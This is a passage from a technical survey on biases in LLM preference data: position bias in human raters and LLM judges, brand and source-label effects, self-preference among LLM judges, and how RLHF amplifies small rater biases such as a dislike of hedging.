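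The share of verdicts that change after a swap is much less sensitive to position bias. With a margin of 1 and no position bias, a rater contradicts their earlier choice in 39% of swapped pairs. A slot advantage of 0.5 raises this only to 42%, although the rater now picks the first slot twice in 31% of pairs and the second slot twice in 11%. The best evidence on position bias in PARIKSHA is therefore that neither slot had a noticeable advantage in the votes across the project, where each model filled both slots equally often.

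Much of the variation between these human studies probably comes from their designs. Raw counts combine the effect of order with differences in response quality, swap tests combine it with rater inconsistency, and majority votes hide some of both. Order also matters more when the two responses are closely matched. A slot advantage of 0.5 moves the vote from 50% to 62% on an even pair, but only from 95% to 97% on a pair with a margin of 3. None of these studies shows a large position bias in people. Only the MultiPref and PRIMEAPE results could include one, and neither study can separate it from the effect of content.

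### LLM judges in 2026

Language models are easier to test than people because a researcher can repeat a question without the model remembering its earlier answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each prompt twice with the responses in the same order and once with them swapped. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed on swapping. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

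Other tests from 2026 found much larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) covers four judges that had to choose between two summaries. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers eight judges of chatbot responses containing advertising. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on the pairs their human raters had labelled.

| Test | Measure | Result |
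|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues, five judges from 2026 | Verdicts that a swap changes, beyond repetition | At most 6% |
| Lukassen and colleagues, eight typed decision models | The same | Up to 24% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, no ties allowed | Same slot chosen in both orders | 24% to 53% |
| *LLMAdBench*, ties allowed | Verdicts that a swap changes | 31% on average, 24% at best |
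| Mikhailov and colleagues, ties allowed | Verdicts that a swap changes | 13% to 69% |

Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All eight models tested showed position bias, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Five of them are language models fine-tuned to make decisions.

Part of the gap arises because the judges in the other tests include older and smaller models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first response almost exactly half the time, within 0.2 percentage points, while the small Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from half. Another part arises because some pairs are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, and used teachers' ratings to measure the true difference.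 When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs with the widest differences, but in only 66% of those with the narrowest.

Brocai and Becker argue that such flips do little harm to a ranking, since the Bradley-Terry model already gives each text in a close pair a nearly even chance of winning. Overall, only 22% of Gemma-3-4B's verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, yet its ranking of the texts correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, about the same as for a judge that kept 78%. This is less reassuring for training labels, because a reward model often has to learn from close pairs.

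The direction of the bias also varies by task and model. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it had picked the first slot in 97% of cases on the school texts but in 3% on student essays. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the slot effect for each judge from swapped pairs of summaries. The effect was near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot once. A correction based on one task or model may therefore increase the bias on another.

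A judge with little average bias toward either position can still change its verdicts when the responses swap places. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B favoured neither position overall but changed 32% of its verdicts after a swap.

### What random order does to the labels

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model first. The new model's true margin is −0.3, so it should win 43% of the time. A slot advantage of 0.5 raises the margin to 0.2, so raters choose the new model 55% of the time. The bias reverses the result, and collecting more labels in the same order would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

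Now let a coin toss decide the order for each comparison. If the better response leads by a margin $d$, half of the raters see it first and act on $d + g$, while the other half see it second and act on $d - g$. The better response wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+g) + \sigma(d-g)\big]$$

In the example above, the new model wins 55% of comparisons when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. The average, 43%, is almost exactly right.

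For a margin of 1 and no slot advantage, the better response should win 73.1% of the time. With random order, a slot advantage of 0.5 lowers this to 72.0%, and an advantage of 2 lowers it to 61.1%. Randomising the order turns the bias into label noise, which brings the vote closer to even without favouring either model. The better response still gets more than half of the votes, however large $g$ is. When $d$ is positive, $\sigma(d-g) > \sigma(-d-g) = 1-\sigma(d+g)$, so $\sigma(d+g)$ and $\sigma(d-g)$ add up to more than 1 and their average is more than one half.

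A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels learns a smaller margin than the true one:

| True margin | Learned margin, $g$ = 0.5 | Learned margin, $g$ = 1 | Learned margin, $g$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

If the whole imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference came from order, the slot advantage would be 0.13, and randomising the order would shrink a margin of 1 only to 0.996. Random order therefore corrects a bias of that size almost completely. Stronger biases increase the number of labels needed, even when they average out. To detect a small difference between two models, a project with a slot advantage of 0.5 needs about 13% more labels than one with no position bias. With an advantage of 2, it needs almost six times as many.

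A developer who stores the order can recover most of this loss by adding the slot as a feature in an extended Bradley-Terry model, as the Search Arena analysis did with citation count. Training then estimates $g$ along with the scores, and the margins no longer shrink. With an advantage of 2, the project would need 2.4 times as many labels instead of almost six times as many. But the usual training triple leaves out the slot, so anyone who later downloads such a dataset can't correct for the order or check whether it mattered.

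Randomising the order keeps position bias from consistently favouring one response, because either response can appear in either position. It doesn't remove bias from a visible model name, which stays with its response in both positions.

### Why each rater needs an independent order

Many projects collect several votes per pair. If a project shuffles the two responses once and shows every rater the same order, each model still appears first about half of the time across the whole dataset, so order doesn't skew the average win rates. But the votes on any one pair all share the same order bias.

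Raters who ignore the content can look reliable if they all see the responses in the same order, and randomising the order separately for each rater exposes this. Three raters who always click on the first response without reading anything will always agree if they see each pair in the same order. If the labels record which model won, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with that expected by chance, is then 1. If each rater gets an independent random order, any two of them choose the same response only half of the time, and alpha is close to 0.

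Milder biases have the same effect on a smaller scale. The next table compares a slot advantage of 1 with no slot advantage, for an assumed margin of 1.

| | No position bias | Shared order | Independent orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Majority of three picks the better response | 82% | 73% | 77% |

Showing all three raters the same order gives the highest alpha but the worst majority labels. When the worse response comes first, all three are inclined to make the same mistake, and voting can't correct it. Randomising the order separately for each rater means the advantage of coming first doesn't always go to the same response, so some of the errors cancel, at no extra cost. With an even number of raters, a project can do better still by showing each order to half of them.

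If the order is shuffled separately for each rater, "left" refers to different responses for different raters, so the researcher has to convert each click to the response it selected before measuring agreement. The safest approach is to name the two responses in each pair X and Y at random, keep those names the same for every rater, and record which one each rater chose.

### Coin tosses, exact balance and swapped copies

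A coin toss balances the order only on average. In 100 comparisons, it could put the new model first 60 times. With a slot advantage of 0.5, two equally good models would then be expected to split the votes 52.4% to 47.6%. In 10,000 comparisons, an equally unlikely imbalance would put the new model first 51% of the time and shift the expected result by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

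Exact counterbalancing removes this imbalance by putting each model first in exactly half of the comparisons. The balance has to hold for every pair of models, which takes some planning. If a model always comes first against one rival and always second against another, its positions are balanced overall, but both results are biased. When the models are evenly matched and the slot advantage is 0.5, exact balance improves the precision of the win rate as much as collecting about 6% more labels would.

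Both methods also let the developer test for position bias without collecting more labels. Once the developer has randomised or balanced the order, response quality can't favour either slot in the long run, so a consistent surplus of wins for one slot must come from the order. With 10,000 independent labels and margins around 1, the developer can detect a slot advantage of about 0.05 by counting each slot's wins. With 200 labels from one rater, the developer can detect an advantage of about 0.35. Each rater's count is worth checking because raters who favour the left can cancel out those who favour the right, making the overall count look balanced.

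Showing pairs in both orders costs more, and the share of pairs can be anything from a small sample to the full dataset:

| Design | Extra judgements | What happens to a slot advantage | What the developer can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model always first | None | It adds to that model's margin | Nothing, because slot and model are inseparable |
| Random order | None | It becomes noise | The average lean, and each rater's lean |
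| Exact counterbalancing | None | It becomes noise, with no chance imbalance | The same, slightly more precisely |
| Random order plus swapped copies of 10% of pairs | 10% | It becomes noise | Also how often a verdict survives a swap |
| Every pair in both orders | 100% | It balances out within each pair | Also which verdicts changed |

The swapped copies alone are a weaker test for an average lean than the free count. They are more useful for measuring how much individual labels depend on the order, but the project would also need to repeat some pairs in the original order, as Lukassen and colleagues did for LLM judges. Without those repeats, a rater who is merely inconsistent looks biased. People may also remember a pair, so some time has to pass between the two showings.

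LLM judges are often asked in both orders because a second query is cheap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and counts anything else as a tie. If the judge's two answers are independent, the slot advantage $g$ cancels exactly under this rule, and a consistent win for the better response is $e^{2d}$ times as likely as a consistent loss.

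The exponent also shows that discarding those ties doubles the margin. With a margin of 1 and a slot advantage of 0.5, 58% of pairs get a consistent verdict, and the better response wins 88% of them instead of 73%. Training on only the consistent pairs therefore makes a reward model overconfident, as training on unanimous pairs does. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders keeps every pair. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

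### An evaluator that learned to prefer the first response

A pairwise reward model can develop its own position bias, even if the developer randomised the order for human raters. A paper from April 2026 reported that a small evaluator could pick the response people preferred 95.2% of the time. The corrected version from November, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), withdrew that result because the evaluator had mostly been picking the first response.

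The evaluator, a network with 4.7 million parameters, took as input the internal states of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, as that model processed two responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. A positive score meant that the first response was better. Kirin shuffled the order of the responses during training but always put the preferred response first in testing.

Kirin reran the test on 8,552 pairs. The evaluator was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred response came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first response in both orders. When Kirin combined the scores from both orders, accuracy was 64.7%, which is the best estimate of how much the evaluator had learned about the responses themselves.

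To combine the scores, Kirin split each one into two parts. If $f(A,B)$ is the score with A first, then

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A,B) - f(B,A)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A,B) + f(B,A)\big]$$

Suppose the content part is 0.8 in favour of A and the order part is 1.26, this evaluator's average. The score for the first response is then 2.06 when A is first and 0.46 when B is first. Both scores are positive, so the evaluator picks whichever response comes first.

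To check for order effects in the original paper, Kirin swapped the order of the responses in 100 pairs and found that the two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not detect a fixed bonus for whichever response came first.

Testing the evaluator after each pass through the training data shows how misleading the fixed order was:

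| Passes through the training data | Accuracy, preferred response always first | Accuracy, both orders combined | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content barely changed between passes, but its preference for the first slot rose and then fell. As a result, its performance on the fixed-order test appeared to peak after two passes and then collapse. Because responses were shuffled during training, favouring the first slot gave the evaluator no long-run advantage, and the preference was gone by the fourth pass. But shuffling didn't stop the preference from arising, and Kirin had originally reported the version in which it was strongest.

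Testing in random order would have given that version an accuracy of 57.1%. This would have revealed the inflated accuracy, but it would also have understated the evaluator's ability, because the slot bonus would still have made many individual verdicts wrong. Scoring every pair in both orders separates the two problems.

Developers can also reduce the bias during training. Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise evaluator that wrote a comparison before naming the winner. It scored 88.1 on the benchmark RewardBench when the training data included a swapped copy of each pair, and 86.8 without the copies. The copies also double the number of examples, so position may not explain the whole difference. A stricter solution is to design the evaluator so that it cannot favour either position. In a later experiment, Kirin did this by using only the content part as the output of a new network, so that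 swapping the responses always reversed the sign of the score. Such a network can still compare the two responses directly.

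## Does knowing which model or company wrote a response change the choice?

A brand effect is a change in a rater's judgement that comes from knowing, or believing they know, which model or company wrote a response. For example, a rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule may choose the one labelled ChatGPT over one labelled with a model they have never heard of, partly because of the name.

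Some source labels show only whether a person or an AI wrote the text, while others name the model or company. Evidence from human raters is much stronger for the first kind. In several experiments, people saw the same text under "human" and "AI" labels, but the most direct tests of rival model names used LLM judges instead of people.

### Why random order doesn't help

Random order turns position bias into noise, but a visible name stays with its response. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the response with the better-known name, and $b$ is the advantage that the name gives it, then

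$$P(\text{rater picks the better-known name}) = \sigma(m + b)$$

When the responses are equally good and $b$ is 0.5, the better-known name wins 62% of votes in either slot. If the first slot adds an advantage of 0.5 and the order is randomised, that name wins 73% of votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which still averages about 62%. A slightly worse response can therefore win if it carries the better-known name, as it can when the order is fixed.

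Brand bias is also harder to correct for afterwards than order bias. A developer who recorded the order of the responses can estimate the effect of position, because each model has appeared in both positions. But if raters always saw a model's name, the developer can estimate only the combined effect of its quality and its brand. To separate the two, the developer needs some votes with the names hidden or swapped.

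### The same text under "human" and "AI" labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested raters' choices with true labels, no labels and swapped labels. Paid online workers compared a human-written text with one from ChatGPT, Claude or Llama. They judged which version of a Wikipedia introduction was more readable, which summary of a news article was better, or which paragraph argued a position more convincingly. In the swapped condition, the AI's text was labelled "Human Generated" and the person's text "AI Generated". The researchers collected 1,800 judgements for each task in each condition.

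| Task | Chose the human's text, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Implied advantage of the "human" label, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI's text. They preferred the person's text when the labels were correct, and the AI's by a wide margin when the labels were swapped.

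The last column follows from the Bradley-Terry model. True labels add $b$ to the human text's margin and swapped labels subtract it, so $b$ is half the difference between the two log-odds:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{swapped}}}{1-p_{\text{swapped}}}\right]$$

For rephrasing, the log-odds are 0.61 and −0.77, and half the difference is 0.69. An advantage of that size would split the vote between two equally good texts about 67 to 33.

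The paper's headline figure, a preference of over 30% for text labelled human, is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, the human text's share rose by 16 percentage points from 48.8%, an increase of about a third.

When Zhu and colleagues asked the workers to guess which unlabelled text a person had written, they were wrong 43% to 50% of the time, so they could hardly have told human and AI writing apart without labels. The texts in each pair were also closely matched in length and content, which made the label one of the few clear differences between them. This makes the study a good test of whether a label can change a choice, but probably a poor guide to how often it does when the responses differ more.

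### A smaller effect on answers to popular questions

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) used responses that differed more. It paired a human answer to each of 25 popular questions, mostly from Quora, with one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. A random subset of the 846 people in the final sample could see whether each answer came from a person or an AI.

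People chose the human answer 29% of the time when the source was hidden and 33% when they could see it. They still favoured the AI's answers by about two to one once they knew the source, despite the paper's title. The shift is about 0.17 on the Bradley-Terry scale. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the shift from no labels to true labels is 0.61 to 0.66.

Even the small effect is less certain than it looks. Each participant judged up to five pairs, so the judgements weren't independent, but Parshakov and colleagues grouped their standard errors by gender instead of by participant, which leaves too few groups for the method to work well. The AI answers also tended to be longer. This may explain part of their lead, but not the shift when the source was disclosed, because participants who were told the source and those who weren't saw the same set of answers.

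### Labels and bad arguments

A source label could also affect whether raters notice mistakes. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels at all. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

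| Source label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Ratings of the sound comments hardly varied with the label and averaged 3.84. The "human" label made people more lenient towards bad arguments, but the "AI" label didn't make them harsher than they were with no label. Participants who saw one of the two human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, and Nahar and colleagues suggest that they relied more on quick impressions. If so, a "human" label makes raters less likely to notice errors.

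An effect of almost one point on a five-point scale is surprisingly large, and I'd want to see it repeated before relying on its size. The instructions drew attention to the source before the task began, and participants rated one comment at a time instead of choosing between two. The three LLM judges in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave much the same ratings under every label.

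*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports a smaller gap for personal advice. The 500 participants rated the overall quality of advice at 3.91 when it was labelled as human-written and 3.60 when it was labelled as AI-written. The advice's actual source explained far more of the variation than the label did, and the label had no significant effect on two other measures.

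### Experiments in which labels changed little

Some experiments have found that a label changes people's opinion of the author but not of the text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people each read three short human-written pieces of the same type (news reports, travel descriptions, health posts or jokes). Randomly assigned labels credited one piece to a person, one to a person "with AI assistance", and one to AI.

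Participants were slightly less satisfied with the piece labeled "AI-generated" than with the one labeled as human (3.27 against 3.36 out of 5) and thought its creator less qualified. But the label had no significant effect on how original, trustworthy or well presented they found the writing. Participants also chose among the three pieces, for example by picking a museum to visit or an article to share, and the labels didn't significantly affect these choices either. Almost nobody mentioned the source when explaining their decision. People who chose a health post about anxiety often said that they had experienced anxiety themselves.

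Choosing among three different museums is more natural than choosing between two rewordings of the same paragraph, but it is a weaker test of the labels' effect because people have many other reasons to prefer one museum.

Labeling who wrote a message may also have no effect on how persuasive it is. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, 1,601 US residents read messages about policies such as drug imports and pay for college athletes. Labels saying who wrote a message didn't affect how much it changed their views.

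These experiments suggest that labeling a text "human" can win it votes, mainly when people have little other reason to prefer one text over another. I'd treat this as a working guess, since the experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and how prominently they displayed the label. But preference datasets often contain close pairs, where a small advantage matters most.

### Do people respond to the names of models and companies?

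The evidence about people and model names is much thinner. A few experiments come close to the question, and their results are mostly reassuring.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly told 1,502 US adults that the same health advice came from a human nurse, ChatGPT or an unbranded "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when attributed to the human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant, but the ChatGPT name may still have had an effect. Participants were told that ChatGPT was a general-purpose system and that the AI nurse was a medical one, so a benefit from the familiar name could have cancelled out a benefit from specialisation.

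In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 US adults debate a chatbot presented as either "DiscoveryAI", an American model, or "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one. Both models were invented, and the chatbot was always GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the change didn't differ significantly between the two names.

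Before the conversation, participants had less trust in the Chinese model's honesty and good intentions, but not in its competence. The lower trust didn't make its arguments less persuasive, although Liu and colleagues can rule out only a moderate or larger difference, not a small one. Their evidence was weaker for the political topic than for the non-political one. The study also used an invented company, which had no record for participants to admire or resent.

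A reputation for quality might matter more than a country of origin. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), British participants chose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three, though both ran on GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, which favoured the three-star model, those who chose that model were less satisfied afterwards than those who chose the five-star one, with median satisfaction scores of 5.33 and 6.00.

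Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people's lower expectations made their experience worse. But participants picked the model themselves, and those willing to give up two stars to save energy may also be harder to please. Assigning the star ratings at random would show which explanation is right. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for public leaderboards, because a high ranking could improve people's later opinion of the same model.

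None of these three experiments showed people two responses side by side under rival names, so we can't use them to estimate $b$ for a preference project that displays the names. The value of about 0.7 from "human" and "AI" labels is not a safe substitute.

### LLM judges shown true and false names

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether swapping the model names on posts changes which ones language models prefer. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title, with no names, true names or false names. The table shows how often each model picked its own post.

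| Judge | No names | True names | Own post under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as "Claude") |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as "Gemini") |

Models generally judged a post more favorably when it was labeled "Claude" and less favorably when it was labeled "Gemini", whichever model had written it. Gemini also judged posts under its own name less favorably, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the pattern. The models may have learned these names' reputations from their training data, though the experiment didn't test this.

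Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points. The largest shift stated in their written results is about 42 points, for Claude's posts when labeled "Claude" versus "Gemini". Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 points. The judges were three models rather than people, the experiment used only ten titles, and newer models have since replaced all three judges.

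*Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o judged medical answers, it showed little bias towards its own in a blind comparison, but awarded itself more wins when it knew which answers were its own. The win rate changed by 13 points.

Newer models don't seem to need names to favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question. They measured bias by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven models gave it. If the others placed an answer fourth on average and its own model placed it second, the bias was 2. Comparing ranks for the same answer keeps a model from looking biased just because it writes good answers.

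With names hidden, all eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by almost three places, and Claude Opus 5 by about one. When the researchers showed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias on those questions fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resemble their own. A judge could do this without recognising the author if it has the same idea of a good answer as the model that wrote it.

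This result is compatible with the one from the blog posts, because the medical study measures only whether a judge favours its own answers more than other judges do. It would not detect a reputation effect that all the judges share. If the name "Claude" raised an answer by one place in every judge's ranking, for example, the subtraction would cancel the effect. Hiding names is therefore still worthwhile with LLM judges, but a developer who wants to limit self-preference also needs judges from different model families.

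### How projects hide the source

The basic safeguard is to replace model and company names with neutral labels such as "Response A" and "Response B", but this works only if raters can't match the labels to the models. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers to digital-circuit problems under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", but they had picked the models themselves and knew which was which. A project should also remove logos and system messages, and use the same font and layout for both responses.

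Hiding model names is harder on public sites, because visitors want to know which models they have been talking to. Arena tells them only after they vote, and the vote has to be final by then so that they can't change it after seeing the names.

A response can also reveal which model wrote it, for example by naming the company when a user asks "Who made you?" Arena leaves out votes from such conversations. Suppose a site kept them, and they made up 5% of the votes between two equally good models. If the better-known name had an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, that model would win 50.6% of all votes instead of 50%. This error is small, but neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard can be only about a point apart.

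Discarding votes can also remove useful data. A simple search for company names would exclude conversations in which the user asked for a comparison of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for help with Google's software, so the leaderboard would measure less well how models handle those subjects. A better filter searches for statements in which a model identifies itself, and applies the same rule whichever response won.

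Even with every name removed, a model's characteristic style can still reveal the author to someone who uses it often.

### The case for showing the names

People normally know which model they are using, so a blind test leaves out part of the real decision. *Human-AI Interaction* defends its named comparisons on these grounds, as a way to see how familiarity affects students' trust and their sense of which answer is correct. But it describes no blind group, and the students chose which models to compare, so the results can't show how much of a model's success came from its name.

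Relying on a name can also be sensible. Suppose a rater can't tell which of two answers is right, but knows that one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If exactly one answer is right and the models make mistakes independently, the better model wrote it with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.73$$

A rater who always chose by the model or company name would do much better than one who guessed. A buyer may also care about a company's prices, its privacy policy or whether it will still be in business next year, none of which is visible in a response.

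This is a reason to hide model names when collecting training labels. A rater who follows the name records what they already believed about the model, so the label doesn't show which answer is better. On a leaderboard, the same habit would let old reputations affect new rankings, and an unknown company's model could lose even with equally good responses. I think named tests are worth running to learn which product people will adopt, but their results shouldn't go into the same dataset as blind votes.

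To learn both things, a developer can randomly assign raters to see no names, true names or swapped names, and explain the deception afterwards. The formula for $b$ then gives the brand advantage. With 1,000 independent votes on evenly matched pairs for true names and the same number for swapped names, the test would usually detect an advantage of about 0.13, enough to turn an even vote into 53% to 47%.

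## Which of these biases reach the reward model and the trained model?

Raters' careless clicks mostly shrink the gaps between the scores that a reward model learns to give different responses. But when raters share a bias, such as a dislike of hedged answers, the reward model learns to score those answers lower. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to avoid hedging almost always, even if the raters' preference was mild.

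### What noise and bias do to the learned scores

Suppose raters hit the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, whichever response they like better. If they would otherwise choose the better response with probability $p$, the label favours it with probability

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$$

When the true margin is 1, $p$ is 73.1%. The slips lower this to 68.5%, so the reward model learns a margin of 0.78. The better response still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below 50%.

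Now suppose that raters make no slips but dislike hedges, and that a hedge lowers a response's score by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The table shows what a reward model would learn about a pair in which only the better response is hedged.

| True lead of the hedged response | Learned lead, 10% random slips | Learned lead, steady penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
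| 2 | 1.42 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.5 |

Slips shrink a large lead more than the penalty does, but only the penalty can put the worse response ahead, which happens whenever the hedged response is better by less than 0.5.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the penalty more precise but doesn't remove the penalty. On evenly matched pairs, a developer could estimate it with a standard error of about 0.21 from 100 labels or about 0.02 from 10,000, and both estimates would centre on 0.5.

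*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this is true even if raters work independently. Errors that push different raters in different directions act like the random slips, and so does any advantage an answer gets from its position when the order is random.

### How training enlarges a small gap

If $\beta$ is again the weight on the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible trained model has a simple form:

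$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so the formula applies to it too.

Suppose two answers are equally good but one has a hedge, and raters choose the one without it 62% of the time. The reward gap is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds against hedging grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A model that hedged half of the time before training would then hedge 0.7% of the time afterwards.

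| $\beta$ | Odds against hedging multiply by | Share of answers with a hedge, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | Less than 0.01% |

At $\beta = 1$, the trained model hedges as often as raters choose the hedged answer. At lower values, it almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefers. When $\beta$ is 0.1, even a shift from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose the hedged answer would raise the model's rate of hedging from 50% to 77%.

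The formula enlarges real differences in quality in the same way. If a hedged answer is better by a margin of 1, it still leads by 0.5 after the penalty, and training multiplies its odds by 148. Training favors the worse answer only when the bias is larger than the difference in quality.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned a gap of exactly 0.5, that the two answers differ in nothing else, and that training reaches the best solution, which real training runs don't. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) scored good and bad responses from a standard benchmark with five public reward models. The average gap between good and bad was 20.2 points for one model and 2.8 for another, so the same $\beta$ would allow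 far more change with the first. The factor of 148 therefore shows how strong the effect could be and is not a forecast for any particular model.

### Hedges in public datasets and older models

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia games with Marvin, also looked for the origin of models' confident wording. They searched four public preference datasets for hedges and found them in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). These raters seem to have disliked hedges but not to have favored expressions of certainty.

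The difference is statistically significant but small. If no pair had hedges in both texts, the hedged text won about 47% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would reduce a model's hedging from 50% of the time to 24%, a large drop but far smaller than the fall to 0.7%. If some pairs had hedges in both texts, the gap would be somewhat larger.

The researchers then tested an open reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

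Raters' actual choices were far less lopsided. The test inputs were fragments with no answer in them, unlike the complete texts in the training data, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model rates ordinary responses. Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on complete answers. When an answer was wrong, the model scored the plain version above the hedged one in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. The model does penalize hedging, but the gap of 5.89 probably overstates how much.

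To see whether the pattern continues in trained models, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after RLHF. When the models used either hedges or emphatic wording, the versions from before RLHF used more hedges and those from after used more emphatic wording. This fits the reward scores, since emphatic openings scored above hedged ones, though well below plain ones, and most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty.

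These links don't form a single causal chain, because the datasets and the reward model were public, while OpenAI and Meta used their own labels and reward models. The LLaMA-2 comparison also combines RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, so those examples could have caused part of the change. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices. In the other three, hedged texts could have lost for reasons besides the hedging, since a writer who hedges may also know less. To isolate the effect of the labels, a researcher would have to change only how often hedged answers win, train a reward model and a language model on each version of the data, and compare the results.

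### Lists, jargon and vague claims

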